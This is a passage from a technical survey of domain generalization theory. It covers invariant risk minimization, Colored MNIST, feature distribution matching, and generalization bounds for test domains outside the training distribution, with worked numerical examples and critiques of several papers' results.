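Minimizing the worst training-domain risk instead of the average still doesn't select X₁. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the min-max predictor also minimizes some weighted average of the training risks, and any such average favours X₂ here.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the pair with the lowest training risk among those where w is the best possible classifier on the features in every training domain separately:

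$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\sum_{i=1}^NR_{P_i}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_{P_i}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every }i.$$

For the squared and logistic losses, the constraint means that the average label for given feature values is the same in every domain where those values occur. The values can still be more common in one domain than in another.

Solving the problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every domain for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1, in which Φ already outputs the prediction and w is just a number fixed at 1:

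$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[R_{P_i}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_{P_i}(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big|^2\Big].$$

The derivative measures how fast the risk in domain i would change if all the predictions were scaled by the same factor. If it is zero, no such rescaling would lower the risk in that domain. With λ = 0 the method is pooled ERM, and a larger λ puts more weight on the constraint.

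### Colored MNIST under both aims

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a data set of coloured digits, to test this method. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They flip 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit by its shape is wrong 25% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green according to the label, but the colour is wrong at a rate that depends on the domain.

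| Domain | Shape is wrong | Colour is wrong | Colour and shape agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Training domain 2 | 25% | 20% | 65% |
| Test domain | 25% | 90% | 30% |

The last column can be computed from the other two, because colour and shape agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the first domain, they agree with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

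The IRM constraint rules out colour because the label that goes with red has a probability of 90% in one training domain and 80% in the other. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, so it satisfies the constraint. A representation that ignores the image also satisfies it, but has a higher risk. (The loss matters here. With zero-one loss, "follow the colour" is the best classifier on colour in both training domains, and the constraint would accept it.)

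In the experiment, pooled ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. The comparison is biased towards IRMv1, though, because Arjovsky and colleagues picked its settings partly by accuracy on the test domain, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

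Whether colour is a mistake under μ depends on how common reversed domains are. Suppose μ produces a reversed domain with probability q, and otherwise a domain like the training ones. The colour rule then has an average domain risk of

$$0.15\,(1-q)+0.9\,q=0.15+0.75\,q,$$

which is lower than the shape rule's 0.25 as long as q is below 0.1/0.75, or about 13%. Among rules that see one image at a time, colour is the best choice for q below 13%, and shape is the best choice from there up to 80%. So if reversals are common enough to matter for the average, and the training domains include a fair share of them, pooled ERM learns to use shape without any invariance constraint.

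With q = 10%, the two aims conflict. The colour rule has the lower average risk, 22.5%, but it is wrong on 90% of the images in a tenth of the domains, so a guarantee for 95% of domains is better for shape, even though it still relies on μ. Aiming for low risk in most domains instead of low average risk gives part of the protection that invariance researchers want. But neither this aim nor the min-max rule helps if the learner has only the two training domains in the table, because colour is better than shape in both.

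A rule that also uses an unlabelled sample from the new domain can do better than both rules. If colour is wrong with probability b, it agrees with shape with probability 0.75 − 0.5b, which can be measured without labels. The marginal distribution of the inputs therefore determines the posterior, so marginal transfer learning can match the best classifier for each domain. The best adaptive rule follows colour in ordinary domains and reverses it in reversed ones, where it is wrong 10% of the time. With q = 10%, its average risk is 14.5%. A hundred unlabelled images are enough to distinguish 65% agreement from 30% with an error rate below one in a thousand.

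The learner would normally need reversed domains in training to discover this. It can do without them if it can assume that shape is wrong 25% of the time in every domain, independently of colour. The agreement measured on an unlabelled sample then gives b, and an agreement of 30% means b = 90%. So the assumption that makes the shape rule safe can also cut the error in the reversed domain from 25% to 10%.

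### Features with the same distribution in every domain

A separate line of work looks for features that follow the same distribution in all training domains. It began inside the two-stage model, with Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. They represent each domain by its kernel mean embedding, as marginal transfer learning does, and define the *distributional variance* as the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean:

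$$\mathbb V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\|\Psi(P_i)-\Psi(\bar P)\big\|^2,\qquad\bar P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^NP_i.$$

If the kernel is the product of two readings, and two patients have average readings of 40 and 60, the distributional variance is 100. With a Gaussian kernel, the distributional variance is zero only when all domains have the same marginal.

Domain-invariant component analysis looks for a few directions in the kernel's feature space that make the distributional variance small while preserving the relation between inputs and labels. Its error analysis adapts that of Blanchard and colleagues. The bound shrinks when the distributional variance of the transformed data or the complexity of the transformation falls.

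For example, suppose a calibration error shifts two of a patient's cell attributes by the same amount. The shift cancels in the difference between the two attributes, so if lymphocytes differ from other cells in that difference, one cut-off works for every patient. If the error shifts only CD45, it can't be removed using a single cell's CD45 reading alone. Matching the patients' distributions would then mean discarding CD45, whereas marginal transfer learning could move the cut-off for each patient.

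Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, also assume a distribution over domains. Let D be the domain and R the features of an input. They measure the variation in features by the mutual information I(R; D), which is zero when the features have the same distribution in every domain. Let L\* be the lowest average domain risk of any classifier that sees only R. For a loss between 0 and 1 that behaves like a distance, such as zero-one loss, they prove that a classifier f fixed in advance satisfies

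$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)-R_\mu(f)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{I(R;D)}2}+\frac{2L^*}\varepsilon.$$

If the features match perfectly across domains and determine the label, the right-hand side is zero, so the classifier has the same risk in every domain. Small departures from these conditions quickly weaken the guarantee. Suppose L\* is zero and we want at most 5% of domains to have an excess risk of 0.1 or more. Then I(R; D) can be at most 0.00005. Two equally common domains already reach that value if a yes-or-no feature is present in 49.5% of the examples in one and 50.5% in the other.

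Colour in Colored MNIST shows why L\* matters. Half the images are red in every domain, so colour has the same distribution everywhere, I(R; D) is zero, and a method that matches feature distributions would not reject it. With q = 10%, L\* is 0.225, and for ε = 0.5 the theorem's bound is 0.90. The true share of domains with that much excess risk is 0.10, and Markov's inequality on the average risk alone gives 0.31. Markov's inequality is always better when f is the best classifier for its features, because it then gives a bound of L\*/(L\* + ε). The theorem can improve on Markov's inequality only when the average risk of f is well above L\*.

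Dong and colleagues also bound the gap between the average risk on the training domains and R_μ. Their bound depends on how much information the learned weights carry about each training domain. The weights carry little when every domain pushes them in a similar direction, so they recommend matching gradients across domains as well as features. But the bound also includes a term equal to the average difference between a single domain's risk and the average over μ, divided by ε. For the colour rule with q = 10% and ε = 0.1, this term is 1.35 for any number of training domains, so the bound is uninformative. Because the bound does not assume that the training domains are independent of each other, it does not improve as N grows.

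Matching can also increase error even when it succeeds. Suppose 10% of one patient's cells are lymphocytes and 40% of another's. If the features have the same distribution in both patients, any rule that uses only those features labels the same share of cells as lymphocytes in both. Because the true shares differ by 30 percentage points, the two error rates add up to at least 30 points and average at least 15%, even if the original attributes identify every cell perfectly. In the example with X₁ and X₂, matching leaves no linear combination to use, because each one has a higher variance in the domain with the larger σ². Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention criticism of feature matching in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

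A variant matches the features across domains separately for each label. In Colored MNIST, this keeps shape and rules out colour, because the share of images with a given label that are red varies across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that this variant could solve the task as well as IRM. It would fail if some digits were more common in one domain than in another, which would not harm IRM.

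### Spurious features that look invariant

Features can satisfy the IRM constraint on the training domains and violate it on a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues work out how many training domains are needed to prevent this in a model where the learner has unlimited data from each domain. The label is +1 or −1. Some features are normally distributed around the label times a fixed vector, while the others, the spurious features, are normally distributed around the label times a vector that depends on the domain. The learner sees only a combination of the two kinds of features.

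Suppose a classifier has one stable feature with mean 1 for the label +1, and two spurious features, all with variance 1. In training domain A, the spurious means are (2, 1), and in domain B they are (1, 2). Each spurious feature's mean changes between the domains, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best weight for the sum is the same in A and B. The stable feature alone gives an error of 16%, and adding the sum reduces it to 1%. IRM therefore selects a predictor that uses the sum. In a new domain with spurious means (−2, −1), this predictor is wrong about 93% of the time.

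The sum passes every test in this section because its distribution is the same in A and B, both overall and for each label, and so is the risk of any predictor that uses it. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise extend their results to other objectives, such as penalizing the variance of the risk across domains.

A third training domain with means (2, 2) would rule the sum out, because no weighting of the two spurious features would then have the same mean in all three domains. In general, a weighting that gives the same signal in N domains must satisfy N equations. With k spurious features, the learner can choose k weights and the common signal, so a solution exists whenever N ≤ k. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, if the features combine linearly, the best invariant predictor minimizes the IRM objective if and only if N > k, apart from degenerate cases. For images, they expect k to be much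 larger than the number of training domains.

If the mixture can be nonlinear, they find that even adding domains may not be enough. Near the training domains, the representation they construct outputs only the stable features, but everywhere else it outputs all the features.

1. Draw a ball around the mean of each training domain in the space of spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
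2. Inside the balls, output only the stable features. The predictor then looks perfectly invariant on almost all the training data.
3. Outside the balls, output everything. The share of training examples there is exponentially small in k (about 3 in 10¹⁴ for k = 1,000 and balls with 1.5 times the typical squared radius), and so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny too.
4. Place the new domain far enough away. Nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like pooled ERM. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

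This shows that a bad predictor with an almost perfect score exists, but the construction is contrived, and training a real network might never produce anything like it. Its existence still rules out a guarantee based only on a low value of the objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that a guarantee becomes possible if the training domains cover the space of future ones, but ERM should then do equally well.

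### What the simplified penalty accepts

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 itself can fail with only one spurious feature. They reduce Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, and use two training domains. Shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time in both domains, while colour gives the wrong label 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Labels are +1 and −1, and the table gives half the mean squared error of three predictors, each fitted to both training domains with unlimited data.

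| Colour is wrong | Pooled ERM | Shape only (exact IRM) | IRMv1 with a very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (new) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than pooled ERM does. Its predictor follows shape, with an output of 0.96 when colour agrees and 0.29 when it doesn't. Multiplying these outputs by any constant other than 1 would raise the squared error in every domain of this family, so the penalty is zero. But the predictor is not invariant in the original sense. When colour and shape agree, the average label is about 0.95 in the first training domain but zero in the reversed domain, where both labels are then equally likely.

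More training domains don't help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them, since the same predictor still has the lowest risk among those with no penalty. However, this harms only the predictor's confidence, because all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and so have the same error rate. In experiments with real networks, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss in this case.

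Limited data cause a separate problem. When colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three training domains, and shape is wrong 25% of the time in each, the constraint leads to the shape rule. Kamath and colleagues changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, and then only the constant zero predictor satisfied the constraint exactly. A learner must therefore enforce invariance only approximately, and nobody has a principled way to choose λ.

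Training can also end at a constant predictor in practice. A predictor that gives each label a probability of one half has a logistic loss of 0.69. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports exactly this loss for IRMv1, in training and test, on two variants of Colored MNIST under one way of enforcing the penalty. Another way gave a test loss of 0.69 on one variant and 0.47 on the other. The paper's alternative objective did better, with 0.64 and 0.29, and a reference model that the paper calls an oracle had 0.58 and 0.24.

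Even exact invariance can select the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the domain. If θ is negative in all training domains, IRM picks the second, although its loss is higher wherever θ is positive. This choice raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.03 here, but it is the right choice on average if μ mostly produces negative values of θ.

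### What invariance can guarantee

There are also positive results, which cover domains that no bound under μ can. In the linear setting, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a representation satisfying the IRM constraint on enough sufficiently different training domains also satisfies it on every domain with the same stable relation, including domains far from any in training. For an input with d attributes and a representation of rank r, this requires about d − r + d/r training domains. With ten stable and ten spurious features, that is 12 domains, compared with 11 in the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

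Kamath and colleagues show that almost every pair of training domains has exactly the same invariant predictors as the whole family of domains, provided that the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that describe a domain. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, is determined everywhere by its values in any small region. Colored MNIST meets these conditions, since every probability is a linear function of b. Continuity alone isn't enough, and they give a family in which even infinitely many training domains don't determine the invariances of the rest.

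This result requires unlimited data and exact IRM. For finite samples, Kamath and colleagues cite *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which lets the IRMv1 constraint hold approximately. It bounds the number of examples needed to come close to the loss that the relaxed objective would reach with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues also argue that IRM can beat ERM only when the inputs of the different domains overlap substantially. If they barely overlap, a representation can memorize what to predict in each domain, and the constraint has no effect.

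Invariance can help only when the posterior varies between domains, as it does with colour. Under covariate shift the posterior is shared, and a flexible class contains a predictor that outputs it. This predictor is the best one in each domain, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. It also minimizes the pooled risk, so IRM and pooled risk minimization have the same target.

Pooled training can also pick up a spurious feature it doesn't need. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, trained linear classifiers on digits whose shape perfectly determined the label, together with a two-valued feature that imitated a background colour. The more strongly the background agreed with the label in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the relation. The bounds for pooled ERM can't prevent this because they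 apply equally to every predictor with zero training error, whether or not it uses the background.

One way to expose such features is to make the training domains more varied. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, divide the features of an input into three parts:

- domain-invariant features, which have the same distribution in every domain;
- spurious invariant features, which have the same distribution in all the training domains but not beyond them;
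- domain-variant features, whose distribution already changes within the training domains.

The sum of the two spurious features in the example above belongs to the middle group, and adding a third domain moved it to the last group. Artificial changes to the training data, such as randomly recolouring images, can do the same. Researchers had often treated matching and added variety as opposites, because matching reduces the differences between domains and added variety increases them. Wang and colleagues bound the risk in any target domain using a term for each, and conclude that the two are compatible. Their argument makes sense for spurious invariant features, which matching alone can't detect.

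They bound the risk on an arbitrary target partly because they doubt that anyone can define μ rigorously, since the set of all distributions is infinite-dimensional. This objection seems too strong. When the inputs are vectors of numbers, probability theory has a standard way to define distributions over this set, and statisticians routinely use them (the Dirichlet process, for example). It is harder to tell whether μ describes how hospitals or photographs come about, and a rigorous definition doesn't answer that question.

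### Choosing an aim

The strongest argument for working under μ is that in many problems the domains resemble repeated samples, as a clinic's successive patients do. A correlate of the label that isn't a cause is still useful in such problems, and discarding it can increase the error substantially, as in the example with X₂. The learner doesn't need a causal model, a single stable feature, or more domains than there are spurious features. When the posterior varies between domains, an unlabelled sample can sometimes show how.

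The argument for invariance is strongest when a known part of the world is about to change, or when good results in most domains can't make up for a disaster in one. If the sensor that measures X₂ will be replaced next year, that is a good reason to drop X₂, however well it has predicted so far. Nagarajan and colleagues call it pointless in practice to assume a distribution over domains, because most image collections have three or four training domains, which can hardly represent one. They work with the worst case instead.

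Colored MNIST shows how little a learner can infer about μ from a few domains. Colour is a better choice than shape on average only if fewer than about 13% of domains are reversed. At that threshold, a learner with two training domains would still see no reversal 75% of the time. It would need 21 training domains without a reversal to be 95% confident that the share is below the threshold.

But a shortage of domains hurts invariance methods too. With three training domains and more than two spurious features, some combination of those features will usually look stable, and IRM will use it. Having few domains is therefore a reason to distrust both kinds of guarantee, and choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data about which features can change. With that knowledge, it is often simpler to remove or randomize the unreliable feature, as the greyscale network did. That network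 was about six points more accurate than IRMv1 on the reversed domain and had no penalty to tune.

Whether searching for invariance helps may also depend on how the labels are produced. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, in their paper's closing dialogue, that when people label an image by looking at it, the image causes the label. The posterior should then be fairly stable, and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. When the label comes from somewhere else, such as a biopsy for an X-ray, the posterior is more likely to change between hospitals, and searching for invariance is more useful. Gated blood cells are closer to the labelled images, because the expert works from the plots alone. The bounds under μ fit the problem well for a laboratory that will keep its instruments. If it plans to replace its flow cytometer, it should first find out which attributes the new one measures differently.

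## Why do the guarantees fail for domains outside the distribution the training domains came from?

The bounds under μ allow for domains that are missing from the training data by chance. For example, a laboratory's archive may happen to lack a kind of patient that it could have included. But if the laboratory replaces its flow cytometer, it may start to see data unlike anything in its archive, and the bounds don't cover that change at all.

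### Rare domains and impossible ones

Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder that moves their cells to an unusual part of the scatter plot. A sample of 20 training patients has a 0.95²⁰ chance, about 36%, of including nobody with the disorder, and the learned rule may then mislabel all of these patients' cells. The bounds allow for this, because the disorder can add at most 0.05 to the average domain risk and is harder to miss in a larger sample. For a kind of domain with probability p, the chance of missing it times the most it can add to the average risk is p(1 − p)^N. With N = 20 this is at most 0.018 for any p, well below the sampling terms of the earlier bounds.

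For a domain outside the support of μ, p is zero, so errors on it add nothing to R_μ(f). Two predictors that agree on every domain in the support of μ therefore have the same average domain risk, however differently they behave elsewhere. Increasing N or n does not change this.

No learner can fix the problem. Let T₀ and T₁ be two domains outside the support with the same marginal and opposite labels, so that a cell that is a lymphocyte in T₀ is not one in T₁. Each prediction is right in exactly one of them, and hence

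$$R_{T_0}(f)+R_{T_1}(f)=1.$$

Every predictor therefore has an error of at least one half on T₀ or on T₁. We can't tell from the training data which of the two the predictor will face, because the data come from μ either way. An unlabelled sample from the target domain doesn't help either, because T₀ and T₁ have the same marginal over inputs. If T₀ is instead an ordinary domain from μ, a predictor with 5% error on T₀ has 95% error on T₁, because the labels are flipped.

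A real hospital is unlikely to reverse the definition of lymphocytes. The argument shows only that a guarantee needs some assumption connecting the test domain to the training domains.

### Test domains from a different distribution

The mildest such assumption is that the test domains come from another distribution over domains, μ′, that overlaps with μ. If no domain is more than c times as likely under μ′ as under μ, then for every f

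$$R_{\mu'}(f)=\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\left[\frac{d\mu'}{d\mu}(P)\,R_P(f)\right]\le c\,R_\mu(f).$$

The ratio dμ′/dμ reweights the domains. Risks are never negative, so replacing every weight with the upper bound c cannot lower the average. With c = 4, an average risk of 5% becomes at most 20%.

This limit can't be improved without further information. Suppose the new instrument measured 20% of the patients in an archive and will measure 80% of next year's. The ratio of μ′ to μ is then 4 for those patients and ¼ for the rest. A rule that mislabels 25% of cells from the new instrument and none from the old one has an average risk of 5% on the archive's μ and 20% on next year's μ′. The same factor applies to guarantees that hold for most domains, so a rule that fails on 1% of domains under μ fails on at most 4% under μ′.

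The limit is sharper if we know how the error varies across domains. For a given c, the worst μ′ concentrates on the domains with the highest error, so R_μ′(f) is at most the average error over the worst 1/c of domains. With c = 4, this limit is 17% for the invented rule that has 41% error on a tenth of patients and 1% on the rest.

A laboratory that knows the ratio can also weight its training patients by it to estimate R_μ′ without bias, but the estimate is noisier. With weights of 4 and ¼, 100 patients give an estimate about as reliable as one from 31 unweighted patients.

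If the archive has no patients from the new instrument, the ratio is infinite and the bound disappears. More generally, if a fraction q of the test domains are of kinds μ never produces, and the ratio is at most c on the others, then

$$R_{\mu'}(f)\le c\,R_\mu(f)+q.$$

With q = 0.8, as in this case, the bound is useless.

A domain can also lie outside the support of μ even though its examples are familiar. Suppose every clinic μ produces has 30% children and a new one has 40%, so the new clinic has probability zero under μ. If the distribution of labelled examples among children is the same in all the clinics, and likewise among adults, no labelled example is more than 4/3 times as likely in the new clinic as in the others. The error of a predictor that looks only at x is therefore at most 4/3 of its error in the other clinics. This bound doesn't cover a predictor that also uses the marginal,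 because the new marginal may select an untested classifier.

### Measuring the shift with a divergence

If c is large or infinite, a bound can instead add a penalty for the distance between μ and μ′. The difference in average risk is at most the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of domains. Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference in terms of relative entropy, which gives

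$$R_{\mu'}(f)\le R_\mu(f)+\sqrt{\tfrac12D(\mu\,\|\,\mu')}.$$

The relative entropy D(μ‖μ′) is the average, over domains from μ, of the logarithm of how much more likely each domain is under μ than under μ′. Exchanging μ and μ′ inside D also gives a valid bound, and the two behave very differently:

- If 10% of the test domains are entirely new and the rest come from μ, D(μ‖μ′) is only 0.105, and the bound adds 0.23 to the risk. D(μ′‖μ) is infinite.
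- If a laboratory trains on all patients but uses the rule only for adults, D(μ‖μ′) is infinite, although the density ratio is finite and the first bound applies.

For the change of instrument, D is 0.83 in both directions and the penalty is 0.64, far worse than the 20% from the density ratio.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound of this type for meta-learning, in which the learner also gets labelled examples from each new task. The expected gap between training error and error under the test distribution is at most the sum of three terms. The first is √(2σ²D), where D measures the mismatch between the training and test distributions, and σ measures how widely the loss can vary and equals ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The other two terms depend on how much information the learned parameters carry about the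 training data, and they can shrink as the data grow. The first term does not, so Liu concludes that strong guarantees need a small mismatch.

The theorem's more compact form divides the divergence between the training and test data by the total number of examples, Nn. This is correct if training and test each involve one fixed task, but not for distributions over tasks. In the instrument example, a patient's cells can reveal at most which instrument measured them, so the divergence per patient never exceeds 0.83, however many cells there are. With 1,000 cells per patient, the formula bounds the gap in error at 0.02, but the rule's error differs by 0.15 between the two mixes of patients.

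### The kernel predictor far from its training data

In the marginal transfer predictor of Blanchard and colleagues, each training cell votes for its own label with a weight α_ij, scaled by the similarities k_P between patients and k_X between cells. Suppose both kernels are Gaussian, so neither exceeds 1, and k_X has width s. If x is at least a distance r from every training input, then

$$|\hat f(\hat P_T,x)|\le e^{-r^2/2s^2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}.$$

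With weights that sum to 100, the output is at most 1.1 at a distance of 3s and 0.0004 at 5s. It tends to zero as the new inputs move farther away.

The factor k_P, which is supposed to adapt the classifier to the new patient, stops being informative. If the kernel k′ that builds the embeddings is also Gaussian, embeddings have length at most 1, and those of two distant distributions are almost perpendicular. The squared distance between two embeddings then can't exceed 2, so k_P can't fall below exp(−1/s_P²). Instead, k_P levels off at a value that depends on how spread out each patient's cells are, and no longer on where the new patient's cells lie.

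In the 2017 blood-cell experiments, k_X was linear, so the votes grow with the readings. But k_P was Gaussian in the patients' average readings, so as a new patient's average moves away from the training patients' averages, k_P shrinks much faster than the votes grow. Suppose the training patients' average CD45 readings range from 40 to 60, k_P has a width of 10, and a new instrument reports an average of 500. The nearest training patient is 44 widths away, so k_P is about 10⁻⁴²⁰, which software using standard floating-point numbers would round to zero.

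A score of zero gives no information about the label. The hinge loss is then 1 on every cell, the same as for a predictor that ignores the data. If the score is tiny but not zero, its sign still gives a label, and nothing shows that the label is arbitrary. A laboratory could refuse to label cells with very small scores, but it would also refuse some cells near the boundary in familiar patients.

The rule "at least 10 units above the patient's average" would still work at an average of 500 if the instrument only shifted the readings, so a learner restricted to rules of this form would extrapolate correctly. But if the instrument also stretched the scale tenfold, the correct cut-off would be 100 units above the average, and the learner would be wrong. The learner can't determine which case applies from patients with averages between 40 and 60.

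### Mixtures of the training domains

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, assume that the test domain is an unknown mixture of the training domains. In federated learning, a phone may take part only if it is charging or online, so the training data may not represent the people who will use the model. For weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1, the mixture P_λ gives a random example from domain i with probability λᵢ. The risk of a predictor that looks only at x is then

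$$R_{P_\lambda}(f)=\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_iR_{P_i}(f)\le\max_iR_{P_i}(f).$$

The learner minimizes its worst error on any training domain, as in the min-max rule of Dwork and colleagues. The guarantee is different because it covers every mixture of the training domains, makes no assumption about how they arose, and needs only two of them.

Each domain now needs its own accurate error estimate. Applying the single-distribution bound to each of the N domains, with failure probability δ/N, gives for all f in F and all λ at once

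$$R_{P_\lambda}(f)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\hat R_i(f)+\max_i\left[2\mathcal R_n^{(i)}(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}\right],$$

where R̂ᵢ(f) is the training error on domain i. For twenty domains of a thousand examples, the last term is 0.17 at 95% confidence. The domain term of 0.91 from the pooled bound is gone, because the assumption has replaced sampling from μ. If the domains have different amounts of data, the smallest sample limits the bound. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the theorem of Mohri and colleagues has this weakness too. A phone typically has only a few hundred examples, so the 2021 paper pools phones into larger domains.

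Even with unlimited data, pooled training can do worse than min-max training on some mixtures of the domains. In an example from Mohri and colleagues, every input is the same. The label is always 1 in the first domain and is 0 or 1 with equal chance in the second. Pooled training gives label 1 probability ¾, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.29 on the first domain and 0.84 on the second. The min-max learner gives it probability ½, for a loss of 0.69 on both. Its worst loss is lower by 0.14, but its average loss is higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.56.

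Mohri and colleagues also let the weights range over a smaller set. One such set requires that no λᵢ exceed c/N, which is the training-data version of the density-ratio limit. When N/c is a whole number, the worst mixture is then the average of the N/c worst domains. With 20 domains and c = 4, the learner minimizes the average error on its five worst domains. Setting c = 1 gives pooled ERM, and c = N gives the min-max rule.

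The assumption suits clinics that see the same kinds of patients in different proportions, but it describes calibration differences poorly. Suppose patient A has an average CD45 reading of 40 and patient B one of 60. A patient with an average of 50 is not a mixture of the two, even though the average lies between theirs. Mixing A's cells with B's gives clusters at both patients' positions, while the new patient's clusters lie in between, where neither A nor B has any.

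### Distance from the nearest mixture

If the test domain T is not a mixture of the training domains, a bound can add a term for its distance to one. The set of all mixtures is the *convex hull* of the training domains. We use a distance based on pairs of predictors. Let d(T, P_λ) be twice the largest difference, over pairs in F, in how often the two predictors disagree on inputs from T and on inputs from P_λ. For any reference predictor f° in F, classification error satisfies

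$$\begin{aligned}R_T(f)&\le R_T(f^\circ)+\Pr_T[f\ne f^\circ]\\&\le R_T(f^\circ)+\Pr_{P_\lambda}[f\ne f^\circ]+\tfrac12d(T,P_\lambda)\\&\le R_{P_\lambda}(f)+\tfrac12d(T,P_\lambda)+\big[R_T(f^\circ)+R_{P_\lambda}(f^\circ)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The weights λ are free, so the natural choice is the mixture closest to T, which *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) also uses. Suppose two training clinics have 10% and 30% children and the new one has 40%, and that the distribution within each age group is the same at every clinic. The nearest mixture puts all its weight on the second clinic, and the distance term is at most 0.1.

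The term in brackets accounts for the opposite-label problem. If T has the same inputs as P_λ but opposite labels, d is zero, but the term in brackets equals 1 for every f°. Estimating this term requires labels from T.

Matching the training domains to each other doesn't bring T any closer. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) proves that if all training domains are within ε of each other, in a similar distance based on single predictors, then so are all mixtures of them. This holds because the difference between two mixtures is a weighted average of differences between training domains. The lemma covers only domains inside the hull. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) points out that bringing an outside domain nearer requires diverse data or strong augmentation.

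Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, use the Wasserstein distance W₁ instead. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the distance between examples, then for any λ

$$R_T(f)\le\sum_i\lambda_iR_{P_i}(f)+L\,W_1(T,P_\lambda).$$

The distance has to compare labelled examples. If it compared only the inputs, a domain and its mirror image would be at distance zero, and the inequality would be false.

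They also compare the label proportions and the inputs with each label separately. With π(y) for the share of label y in the training mixture and π_T(y) for its share in T, the extra risk is at most

$$\sum_y|\pi_T(y)-\pi(y)|\,R_y(f)+L\sum_y\pi_T(y)\,W_1(T_y,P_y),$$

where R_y(f) is the error on training examples with label y, and T_y and P_y are the inputs with that label. Suppose 10% of the training cells are lymphocytes and 40% of a new patient's are, and the rule errs on 2% of each type. If the cells of each type look the same as before, the extra risk is at most 0.012. A reversed domain now shows up as a large distance, because its "lymphocytes" look like the other cells in training.

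Yeom and colleagues next bound the distance term by the sum of a training loss that pulls examples with the same label together across domains, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. The distance between two distributions can't exceed that diameter, so the inequality holds for any network, trained or not, and gives no reason to minimize the loss.

Experiments also show that more data from the same domains may not help far away from them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained networks to tell birds from cats in images rotated by 0° and 60°, and tested them at angles from 30° to 150°. With more training images, the error fell steadily for small rotations but not for large ones. They define out-of-distribution data as data outside the convex hull of the training domains. But neither images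 at 30° nor images at 150° are a mixture of images at 0° and 60°, so distance from the training domains explains the results better than membership of the hull.

### A Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein distance between μ and μ′ also gives a bound, and unlike the density ratio, it doesn't require the two distributions to overlap. Suppose we can pair each test domain with a domain from μ so that the average distance within pairs is r. If the error of f changes by at most L per unit of distance between domains, then R_μ′(f) ≤ R_μ(f) + Lr. For example, if a new instrument shifts every patient's readings by 2 units, and each unit raises the error by at most one percentage point, an average risk of 5% rises to at most 7%. Both L and r have to come from outside the training data.

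Cao and Chen (2024), in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, present a bound that involves "the radius of the Wasserstein ball centred on the target". Their theorem is of the PAC-Bayes type, in which the learner outputs a probability distribution over predictors, and the bound charges for how far this distribution has moved from one fixed earlier. Here the learner works one level up, with distributions over such distributions. The main domain term is

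$$\sqrt{\frac{L_0W_1(\mathcal Q,\mathcal P)+\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}},$$

where 𝒫 is the starting point, 𝒬 is what the learner ends with, and L₀ is a constant. This W₁ measures how far the learner has moved, and has nothing to do with the distance between training and test domains. Cao and Chen then assume that it is at most r and interpret r as the radius around the target, but they don't prove a connection. The theorem itself assumes training and test domains from one distribution, so it doesn't cover an outside domain.

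### Interpolation, extrapolation and a repeated game

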